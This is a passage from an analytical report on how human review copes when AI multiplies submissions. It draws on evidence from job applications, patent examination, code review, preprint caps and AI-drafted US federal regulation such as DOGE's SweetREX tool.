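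Across the whole market, the link between tailoring a letter and being contacted fell by 52 per cent, and the link with job offers disappeared. The link with being contacted fell by 70 per cent for letters written with the button and by 36 per cent for the rest. Some of the rest may have been written with ChatGPT, but applicants who still wrote their own letters probably lost much of the benefit too. Similarly, a committee that cannot tell which justifications took real work would have to discount all of them.

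Employers turned to workers' reputations instead. The link between a worker's reputation score and being contacted grew by 22 per cent. Galdin and Silbert found a similar shift: the value of one standard deviation of reputation rose from $28 to $46. But they estimated that reputation and the other visible characteristics they used accounted for only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Relying on reputation also makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

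Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of hires, in wages or in the share of jobs completed. This fits the simulation, in which the main change was in who got the work. But the data cover only the first five months after the button appeared, and there was no unaffected market to compare the market-wide results with. OpenAI had also released GPT-4, a much stronger model than its predecessor, a month before the button.

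### When AI help makes screening better

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments that could check employers' judgements against a known fact about each applicant, which neither of the previous two studies could do. In spring and summer 2023, the researchers recruited 343 people online to write pitches for jobs in data science or consulting, or for new businesses in retail or education. Each person wrote in one field they had worked in and one they had not, first without ChatGPT and then with permission to use it. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing in those fields read eight pitches each, learned which ones had involved ChatGPT, and estimated the chance that each writer was an expert.

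Evaluators rated the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher, but they did not think more of the writers were experts. Their average estimate was 45 per cent with or without ChatGPT, when the true share was about half. They did become less able to tell who the experts were, and screening errors rose by 4 to 9 per cent, depending on the measure. The 4 per cent figure measures how unsure the evaluators were. The 9 per cent figure measures how far their estimates were from the truth, and it is statistically clear only on a logarithmic scale. On the ordinary scale, the average squared error rose from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance.

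The evaluators had little accuracy to lose. Even without ChatGPT, their squared error was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering "50 per cent" every time. Across the whole experiment, they gave real experts an average chance of about 47 per cent and non-experts about 43 per cent. The 4 to 9 per cent therefore measures the damage a 2023 chatbot did to a weak screen, and a better screen could lose more accuracy.

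The study's model explains why AI help could also reduce errors. The quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, expertise, boost from AI and luck. Readers want to know only the expertise. Let V, B and N be the variances of expertise, the AI boost and luck, and let c be the covariance between expertise and the boost, which is positive if AI helps experts more. Everyone in the model makes the same effort, so effort does not help readers tell people apart. The share of the variation in expertise that the pitch reveals is then

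(V + c)² / [V × (V + B + 2c + N)].

Without AI, the share is V/(V + N). If V and N are both 1, the pitch reveals half of the variation. If AI adds a boost with a variance of 2 that is unrelated to expertise (c = 0), the boost is only noise and the share falls to a quarter. If c is 1 instead, the share rises to two-thirds, and readers learn more from the pitch than they did before AI. In this example, AI improves screening once c exceeds about 0.62.

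Across all the experiments, c was slightly negative, though the estimate is uncertain. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately when the writers could use it. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that career educators know enough of their field's English terms to direct the chatbot well, even if their general English is weak.

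Simpler writing help may also do little harm to screening. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, some of whom were given a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar. The tool raised their chance of being hired by 8 per cent, and employers were no less satisfied with the workers they hired. This is compatible with the Freelancer.com results, because employers there had paid for signs that an applicant understood the job, not for generally polished writing.

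A burden can even filter out better applicants. Marginal Revolution's *Should you make it easier for people to apply?* (2021) cites a field experiment in Ethiopia by Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina, in which an employer attracted more talented applicants by paying people a small sum to apply. Applying was expensive, especially for abler jobseekers, so making it cheaper would improve the pool in such a market.

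Written justifications help reviewers judge AI-drafted plans only if good plans get better justifications than bad ones. If a system can write an equally persuasive case for any bus route, the persuasiveness of the case doesn't help reviewers choose between routes. A justification can still be informative if it includes evidence that could not be produced for a bad plan, such as a count of waiting passengers that the committee can repeat.

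### Paying to be noticed

If writing no longer takes effort, applicants could show their interest in some other way, such as by paying. Researchers including John Horton of MIT tested this in two field experiments on a large online job platform. The platform sold applicants "coins" at 15 cents each.

*Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-week experiment in autumn 2021 that let applicants bid coins for the top three places in an employer's list of applicants. It covered 106,788 employers and almost 3.7 million applications. Some employers, chosen at random, saw the winning bidders at the top, labeled "Highly Interested". Others saw the same order without the label, and a control group saw the ordinary list. Applicants didn't know which group an employer was in.

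In the control group, where paying had no effect, employers were still about twice as likely to hire the applicants who had tried to pay. Stronger applicants were therefore more willing to pay. When the payment took effect, it raised an applicant's chance of being hired by a further 41 per cent. About four-fifths of this increase came from the higher position, which got the employer's attention, and one-fifth came from the label.

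The experiment did not show that employers benefited. They made no more hires, spent no more and gave no better ratings than the control group, but they hired more of the applicants who had paid and fewer of the others. LaMontagne reports in *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?*, an article for an MIT research group, that employers who could see which applicants had paid were more likely to rehire the same worker. This would suggest better matches, but the paper on the experiment found no detectable difference in outcomes after hiring.

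The other experiment found a clearer benefit. Workers on the platform had long been able to state their availability for free. When this feature was new, 45 per cent said they were available full-time. By 2021, 88.6 per cent did, and they accepted employers' invitations hardly more often than workers who chose "as needed". In *Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency*, Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025) offered 243,126 workers an "Available Now" badge for two coins, or 30 cents, a week. The badge did not change a worker's place in the search results, and only a random half of 84,425 employers could see it.

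Workers who rented the badge had accepted 53 per cent of their invitations before the experiment, compared with 44 per cent for the others. Employers who could see the badge invited more of these workers without inviting fewer of the rest, and formed 2.6 per cent more contracts. Two years later, workers still received about 50 per cent more invitations on days when they rented it. That later figure is observational, and workers may have rented the badge when they were attractive to employers anyway.

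Both experiments took place before ChatGPT, so neither tested paid signals against a flood of AI-written applications. But language models don't lower the price of a coin, and a worker can spend each coin only once. A platform can also limit signals without charging money for them. LaMontagne describes a trial by Greenhouse, a company that makes hiring software, in which candidates get a limited number of flags to mark a "dream job".

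### From many applicants to one planner

These results apply only partly to an AI system that drafts plans for a committee. They suggest that a scarce resource could supply some of the information that written justifications no longer provide. How well this would work depends on features of job markets that a planning committee may lack.

The payments worked at such low prices because the wrong applicants had little to gain from them. Paying for a top place made an interview more likely but did not improve an applicant's chances in the interview itself. Weak applicants could expect the employer to notice that they were weak, and busy workers had little use for more invitations. A small payment therefore needs a proper review after it. At 30 cents each, 400 bus plans would cost $120 a day, which would hardly deter a planner if approval followed without such a review.

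Applicants also compete with one another. An applicant who pays for the top place pushes somebody else down, and employers can compare the reputations of 63 people. A single planner that submits everything has one reputation, which is little help in identifying which of today's plans is bad. An auction would not work well either, because the planner would be bidding against itself, and in the experiment applicants paid nothing when fewer than three of them bid for a job.

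Limiting the number of flags is more promising because the planner would have to choose among its own plans. The committee would then learn which plans the planner ranks highest, although these may include the ones that harm the remote estates.

The quality of a plan is also harder to observe. A coding job on Freelancer.com often takes a few hours or days, and the employer then rates the worker. The effects of a new bus network may take a year to appear, and may be impossible to separate from those of fuel prices or a new school. Reviewers might still learn to distrust polished writing, as employers on Freelancer.com did within a month. Few of those employers hired often enough to learn from their own results, and Cui and colleagues think they may have learned from news about AI or from seeing so many polished letters. But to learn which new signal to trust, reviewers need to know how earlier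 plans turned out.

Mistakes also do less damage in these markets than in city planning. Employers in the simulation paid lower wages when they hired weaker workers, but a city pays as much for a bad bus plan as for a good one. An employer can also safely ignore most applications, whereas a committee can safely ignore plans only if they are refused by default.

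## Studies of reviewers with too much to review

A patent office has to decide on every application, unlike an employer on Freelancer.com. The best evidence on how less time affects such decisions comes from the US patent office, which reduces the time examiners have to review applications for reasons unrelated to the applications themselves.

### Patent examiners who lose hours when promoted

An American patent application can take several years to reach a decision, but an examiner works on it for only about 19 hours. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied what happens when examiners get less time. The patent office sets the hours by technical field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by 10 to 15 per cent. An examiner who rises from grade 7 to grade 14 has about half as much time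 for the same application.

A rushed patent examiner is likely to err by granting too many patents. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who cannot find and explain a reason to refuse it in the time allowed is supposed to grant it. A merger can likewise go ahead by default when the waiting period runs out.

Frakes and Wasserman studied about 9,000 examiners and nearly 1.2 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so the results do not depend on whether lenient people get promoted more often. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within each small group of examiners, so a promotion does not bring easier cases.

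| Pay grade | Hours for a simple tool | Hours for an AI invention | Grant rate compared with grade 7 | The same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 points | +2.6 points |
| 11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 points | +4.9 points |
| 13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 points | +6.6 points |
| 14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |

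The office granted 68 per cent of all applications, so an increase of 10 to 19 percentage points is large. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as those at grade 7, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

The timing suggests that the lost hours caused the increase. An examiner's grant rate jumped at each promotion, but not after pay rises within a grade, which leave the hours unchanged. The rate fell again if the examiner stayed long enough at the new grade. After more than eight years at grade 14, examiners' grant rates were over 5 percentage points lower than when they arrived there. Examiners may have learned to build better rejections while at a grade, then had less time to use what they had learned after the next promotion.

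Examiners also cut back on rejections for obviousness, the most time-consuming kind. To reject an invention as not new, an examiner needs one earlier document that describes all of it. To reject an umbrella with a torch in the handle as obvious, the examiner may have to find an umbrella and a torch in separate documents and then explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Between grades 7 and 14, obviousness fell by 5 percentage points as a share of all grounds for rejection.

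A higher grant rate would be harmless if the examiners had previously been too strict. To check this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,000 American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards and spend more on each application. Both foreign offices allowed 44 per cent of these inventions. The figure was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by examiners at grade 14 than for those granted by examiners at grade 7. This gap is an average over all the patents, including the many that any examiner would have granted, so the extra patents must have been considerably weaker.

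The foreign offices are an imperfect basis for comparison, and promotion can change more than the hours. From the upper part of grade 13, examiners can sign some decisions without a superior's approval, so they might take less care. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which don't change formal supervision, though supervisors may still have relaxed informally.

Frakes and Wasserman (2020) avoided this problem in a later study of drug patents, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, by using a February 2010 reform that gave every examiner two more hours per application. Signs of validity improved for "secondary" patents, which cover features such as a drug's dosage rather than its active ingredient. Promoting an examiner had the opposite effect on these patents. Soon after a promotion, the share that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points.

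Promotion made no detectable difference to patents on active ingredients, which are easier to check because a chemical structure defines the invention clearly. Promotion also mattered less when the examiner may have had access to the European office's search report. Extra time therefore seems to help most where checking is difficult, and another reviewer's independent search can replace some of that time.

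These results also support the view that review gets worse gradually, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, rather than abruptly, as Romanchuk and Bondar suggest. The grant rate rose in small steps as the hours fell in small steps. But no examiner lost much more than half the original time, whereas the AI system cut the transport committee's time per plan from three hours to 3.6 minutes, so there could still be a threshold between those two reductions.

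More time per application would also have lengthened the queue if the budget had stayed the same. The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017) put the queue at about 550,000 applications.

### A company that doubled its output

Patent examiners lost time because of a rule, while reviewers at one software company lost it because AI helped their colleagues write more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the product.

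The average number of pull requests per developer rose from 21 a month to 44, and by the end the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. It was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI coding tool, or about $19 per pull request. That is much more than the $2 assumed for the bus planner, though probably far less than the developer's time would have cost.

Because the company had also grown, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to review.

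| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 after. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number that received a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Each reviewer did roughly as much careful work as before, and most of the extra pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person, as one would expect if each reviewer's capacity is fixed.

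He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. The AI-written ones took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a final decision. They drew about 9 per cent more comments but needed no more rounds of revision than the others. The 20 per cent refers to calendar time, as the company had no record of how long anyone spent reading.

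The delay grew during 2025 until the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from start to finish, and then it shrank. But among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company had shortened the overall delay by letting more changes skip careful human review.

### What a revert rate can miss

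The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly at the company. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem simply to have been busier. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

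That conclusion is reasonable, but a revert rate misses faults that nobody notices and faults that developers repair with a new change. A company whose staff read less of the code may notice fewer faults. For a typical developer, AI use at the level of April 2026 was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

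The revert rate does not capture undiscovered security holes or code that works but will be hard to change in three years. Faults in code merged in spring 2026 had only a few weeks to be found before the study ended.

The steady rate could also be good news, because human reviewers may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, or the AI reviewers may have caught them instead. The study's data cannot show which explanation is correct. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI and had many new projects, where the tools helped most.

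### Public code and finished software

Studies of public code projects also find that much AI-assisted work is not checked by anyone else. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that a person and an AI tool wrote together received no review or comment from anyone else. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub got no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place.

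*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People there reviewed AI-written pull requests less often, typically by about 8 points, but AI authorship may not be the reason. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people whose work gets little review could account for it. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no visible sign of AI. Reviewers may have had less attention left for human-written code, although some code that appeared to be human-written probably involved AI the study could not detect.

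Finished products may increase less than drafts do. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that users install.

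Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and launching a product. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor substitute for the other. To see what this implies, suppose that the two count equally at some stage and human effort stays the same. If AI output rises to X times its old level, the output of the stage becomes

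Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

times its old level. Doubling the AI output then raises the stage's output by 21 per cent. Multiplying it by ten raises it by 26 per cent, and even an unlimited supply would add almost nothing more.

If this is right, slow human stages still limit a fast planner, as long as nothing can skip them. At the company that doubled its output, changes could increasingly skip human review. But the release data do not show how much of the limit comes from review. Developers may publish on a fixed schedule and put more into each release, or have more code than ideas worth releasing.

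Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app stores. New apps became more common in most of them, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any. The additional apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

### A cap on scientific papers

The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers without waiting for a journal's review, has tried to limit submissions directly. Volunteer moderators check the submissions. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and that moderators restrained the few people who far exceeded it. That limit became much less clear as AI tools improved.

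The server received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. From 1 October 2026, each person may submit only two papers a month. According to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, rejected papers count towards the limit, and nobody may have more than three submissions active at once.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose, to about 42,000 in October. Growth at the average rate of the previous two years would have produced about 41,500. The cap therefore had no visible effect on the total in its first month, although one month is a short trial and submissions vary with the academic year.

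Nobody has established why. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the day after the cap began that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns submitting. The cap also affects only people who would otherwise have submitted at least three papers in a month. If most of the growth comes from additional people who each submit one or two, a limit per person will hardly slow it. Just 21,000 people submitting two papers each would produce October's total.

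Avasthi mainly objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to the hours of volunteer moderators. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Neither gives figures on whether moderators had been letting through more bad papers before the cap, or had more time for each paper after it.

### Complaints from people who used to give up

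A flood of submissions can also consist of things reviewers should see. In *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, Chen (2026) reports that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had grown fivefold by September 2026. Chen credits this figure to the researcher Chris Schmitz but gives no starting date, so it is only a rough indication. Chen attributes the growth to ordinary people who once found the forms too difficult and now use AI to complete them.

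If that is correct, the difficult forms screened complaints poorly, because they also discouraged people with real grievances. A bank that overcharged a customer might have avoided a complaint because the paperwork put the customer off. But the bureau's staff still have to read five times as much, and a complaint about a real overcharge can take as long to investigate as a mistaken one.

### Repeated approval requests

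An hour spent supervising AI agents may be more useful at some times than at others, although models of review capacity usually assume that every hour is equally useful. An agent that edits files or spends money often stops to ask for permission, and its user may approve a long series of requests that all prove harmless. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how this leads to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

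Mitchell and colleagues argue from earlier research and report no new measurements. In one study they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such assumptions save time and are often right. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, who observed that the more a machine does on its own, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in.

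Better evidence would be records of how often people approve these requests and how long they look at each one first. In the studies of code review, the nearest equivalent is He and colleagues' count of silent approvals, which roughly doubled for the median reviewer at the company they studied. But a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, and overload could cause such an increase as easily as fatigue could.

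The difference matters because hiring more reviewers relieves overload but may do little about fatigue. Patent examiners became more likely to reject applications the longer they stayed at a grade, the opposite of what fatigue would produce. They also found problems often, objecting to 72 per cent of applications as obvious. Someone supervising a reliable agent, by contrast, may go days without finding anything wrong. The transport committee would be between the two, with one seriously flawed plan in 20, so its reviewers might lose concentration even with three hours for each plan.

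Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations rotate their reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and add deliberate pauses at important moments. They also warn of a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's responses to train their systems, so a system may learn to repeat actions that users approved without checking.

### What got worse and what nobody measured

Review became shallower where researchers tracked its depth. Patent examiners made fewer of the most demanding rejections, and the software company's reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes. Output was less affected. The company merged most of what its developers wrote, and its revert rate stayed low.

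Only the patent studies directly tested whether reviewers approved worse submissions, and they found that reviewers did. They could test this because foreign offices had also examined the same inventions. Nobody ran a comparable check at the software company, such as having experts re-review a random sample of merged changes. The company had to rely on its own staff to notice faults, and they were reading a smaller share of the code.

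## Case reports from AI-drafted regulation in the United States

The US Department of Transportation has planned to do with regulations roughly what the software company did with code, but with a shrinking staff. In December 2025, more than 100 of the department's employees watched a demonstration of how Google's language model Gemini could write rules, according to the news organisation ProPublica. The presenter took a topic from the audience, typed in some keywords and got back something that resembled a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the legally binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

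Employees also remembered the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that most of a rule's preamble was "word salad" anyway. An agency uses the preamble to explain its reasons and answer comments. If someone sues, judges will read the preamble most closely.

### Twenty minutes for a draft

In January 2026, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review. He said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write the draft. According to meeting notes that ProPublica reviewed, he wanted rules that were "good enough" rather than very good, and said, "We're flooding the zone." One federal technology official, however, thought the department's claim to be leading the government was mostly marketing.

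If each draft took 20 minutes, one copy of Gemini could write 24 in an eight-hour day. If a lawyer needed a week to check one draft, checking that day's output would take 24 lawyers a week. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. In Naito's inequality, the plan raises V, the number of submissions, while the staff cuts lower C, the time available to review them.

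An AI policy from the Department of Transportation (2026), dated 26 August, requires a qualified and responsible employee to review and validate AI results used in a final action document. The policy sets no minimum time for this review and no limit on how many drafts one employee may validate.

Other agencies are short of reviewers too. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture, said the government no longer had the resources to keep a person involved in AI tasks. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Automatic monitoring can detect some failures in the IT systems Rojas was talking about, but not bad reasoning in a safety rule.

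### The tool that started from deletion

Public Citizen's *WaPo* excerpts a Washington Post report on July 2025 slides from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk. The slides describe an AI tool that would scan about 200,000 federal regulations and mark about 100,000 for removal. DOGE wanted those 100,000 removed by January 2026. It claimed that the tool had already produced decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks and had written "100% of deregulations" at the federal consumer finance regulator.

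DOGE presented a version called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that summer. The legal group Democracy Forward later obtained the slides and staff instructions through freedom of information requests. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes them, and DOGE's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) reproduces them.

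SweetREX fills a spreadsheet with one row for each section of the regulations. It compares each section with the underlying statute, assesses whether the statute requires that section, and recommends keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Its nine criteria include legal questions, such as whether the section has a clear basis in the statute, and policy questions, such as whether a rule costs businesses more than it benefits the public. After the staff respond, the software writes the proposed rule and a marked-up copy of the regulation.

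DOGE told HUD's staff that deletion was "the default case". Officials could agree to a deletion by choosing "agree" from a menu, but to keep a section that the tool would delete, they had to explain why in three or four sentences. Deleting a section that the tool would keep required only a one-sentence explanation. In Stephenson's terms, DOGE attached the enactment cost to keeping a rule. If each explanation took ten minutes, defending all 1,083 sections against deletion would take about 180 hours.

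The spreadsheet has columns for policy and legal staff to mark their reviews finished, but the software ignores those columns, so it could write a proposal from a spreadsheet that nobody had finished checking. Lawyers would still edit the proposal before sending it to the White House.

### Hours per section

DOGE estimated the average staff time for each section of a regulation. Writing the proposal would take 0.5 hours instead of 10, analysing and answering more than 100,000 comments 0.2 hours instead of 10, and writing the final rule 0.5 hours instead of 10. The total falls from 30 hours to 1.2, a cut of 96 per cent, but DOGE's slide gives a 93 per cent saving and a 15-fold increase in output. Both figures fit a fall from 36 hours to 2.4, as FedScoop reports. DOGE probably dropped a research step from the table and left the headline unchanged.

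At 1.2 hours each, 100,000 sections would take 120,000 hours of staff time, or about 67 people working for a year. At 30 hours each, the same work would take nearly 1,700 people. If the estimates were right, a project that had been far beyond the government's capacity would become feasible.

The starting figures are at least as doubtful as the savings. The estimate of ten hours for 100,000 comments without AI works out to about a third of a second per comment. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to finish quickly. DOGE's figures are averages per section, so they may spread the work on one set of comments over many sections, but the slide doesn't explain how DOGE calculated them.

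Processing 100,000 comments with AI in 0.2 hours works out to about 0.007 seconds per comment. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* gives a more cautious figure of less than half an hour, or at most about 0.02 seconds per comment. Nobody reads that fast, so HUD's staff would read the software's summaries of groups of similar arguments and choose which ones to discuss in the final rule. If a summary left out a significant comment, HUD would not answer it, and a court could strike down the rule as a result.

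A HUD employee said the tool also made mistakes about the law, wrongly concluding in several places that a regulation went beyond its statute, according to passages of the Post's report reprinted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*. Language models have improved a great deal since then, in mid-2025. But an official could catch such a mistake only by reading the statute, which was the work the tool was meant to save.

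### What agencies have published

| Claim | Public record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| DOGE would remove 100,000 regulations by January 2026 | A government-wide plan from July 2026 targets 702 rules |
| The tool produced decisions on 1,083 HUD sections | An employee confirmed a trial, but no published rule has been traced to it |
| The tool wrote all deregulations at the consumer finance regulator | The claim comes from DOGE's own slides |
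| SweetREX can analyse 100,000 comments in minutes | HUD has not confirmed using it, and its public list of AI uses omits it |
| Gemini can draft a transportation rule in 20 minutes | The department had drafted one aviation rule with AI, still unpublished in January 2026 |

*Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports the figure of 702 rulemakings. One rulemaking can delete many sections, so this figure is not directly comparable with DOGE's target of 100,000 sections, but each of the 702 would have to remove about 142 sections to match it. The 2026 plan still projects savings of $1.5 trillion. *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* (Thubron) reports the same figure from DOGE's slides.

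DOGE has since disbanded. In early 2026, Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* observed that the expected surge of proposals had not reached the White House. The shortfall counts against DOGE's forecast, but it doesn't show that AI drafting fails to raise output, because agencies may never have used the tool widely.

The best-documented uses of AI involve public comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that classifies commenters as supporting a proposal, opposing it or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by subject and detect their tone. Its deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said in July 2026 that AI was already making rulemaking faster, according to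 Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026). He did not name a rule that AI had sped up or say how much time it had saved.

On 3 June 2026, the department's car safety agency published 14 final rules to remove obsolete text, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). There is no public evidence that AI drafted them. This looks like work that AI could have done, but people could have done it too.

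Readers of a published rule usually cannot tell whether AI helped draft it. A person familiar with the SweetREX documents told FedScoop that the Federal Register does not show whether the tool contributed to any HUD rule. Under its August policy, the Department of Transportation will destroy AI prompts and outputs after seven days unless staff have saved them as official records, which will make later checks harder.

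No court is known to have ruled on an AI-drafted regulation by late 2026. The nearest case concerns humanities grants. According to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, DOGE staff asked ChatGPT whether individual grants involved diversity programmes and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters. This became public only because people sued over the cancelled grants.

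Judges already closely question rules written in the ordinary way. In September 2026, federal appeals judges asked whether the Department of Transportation had adequately justified the safety reasons for new limits on foreign truck drivers' licences, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Feds On Immigrant Truck Driver Restrictions*. Officials defending an AI-drafted rule would have to answer the same questions, and they might know less about how its justification was written.

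### Which steps AI shortens

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a rule to change | Comparing regulations with statutes | Checking the tool's reading of the law |
| Drafting the proposal | Writing and much of the analysis | New measurements, meetings and legal editing |
| White House review of the proposal | Preparing the submission | The reviewers' own work |
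| Public comment | Nothing | Usually 30 to 60 days |
| Answering comments | Sorting, summarising and drafting replies | Checking for missed or distorted points |
| Final rule and second White House review | Writing the text | The reviewers' own work |
| Wait before taking effect | Nothing | Usually at least 30 days, or 60 for a major rule |
| Lawsuits | Research and drafting | The court's schedule |

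The fixed comment periods have hardly changed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed 30 to 61 days for comments on five proposals it published in August and September 2026, according to its *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*. It also gave the public more time to comment on a June proposal about aircraft certification, according to a Department of Transportation notice.

A rule can take a long time to finish even when much of its text already exists. The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) restored and expanded procedures that the department had repealed in 2021, so its staff already had much of the text. They still took 346 days to go from the proposal in May 2025 to the final rule in April 2026. According to AAAE's *Regulatory Alert*, the rule was due to take effect 30 days later. Gemini could have saved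 little of that time by writing faster, unless the comments delayed the staff.

AI could save more time on more complicated rules. A major rule with a 60-day comment period and a 60-day wait spends only four months in those two stages. If AI removed most of the remaining work, a rule like EPA's on toxic air pollutants might take a year instead of five and a half. Hundreds of other rules could go through the same two stages at the same time.

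A single White House office has to review the significant rules from every department. If the Department of Transportation sends it ten times as many drafts, the office has to hire more reviewers, skim the drafts or let a queue form. Officials outside the department would then determine how many rules it can issue, however fast Gemini drafts them. The White House can remove this limit by asking its reviewers to read drafts less closely.

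An agency can also avoid the initial comment period. SweetREX drafts both an ordinary proposal and a direct final rule at once, because the second document takes almost no extra effort. DOGE told staff to recommend the direct version for routine changes unlikely to draw serious objections. For urgent changes, staff could recommend an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication and invites comments afterwards. The legal conditions for these shortcuts have not changed, but an agency with both documents ready can try the faster one without extra work.

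In July 2026, the same department slowed some of its rulemaking by restoring formal hearings for certain aviation consumer-protection rules. Crowell's *A Busy Week for Aviation Regulatory Developments* lists requirements that include a neutral hearing officer, a chance to present testimony and proposed findings of fact. Witnesses and a hearing officer can attend only one hearing at a time, so these steps limit the number of rules the department can make, which a waiting period does not. The hearings apply to new protections for passengers, while the drafting tools serve mainly to remove rules. An administration that controls both can therefore make the changes it favours easier to enact than others.

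### Writing as evidence of thought

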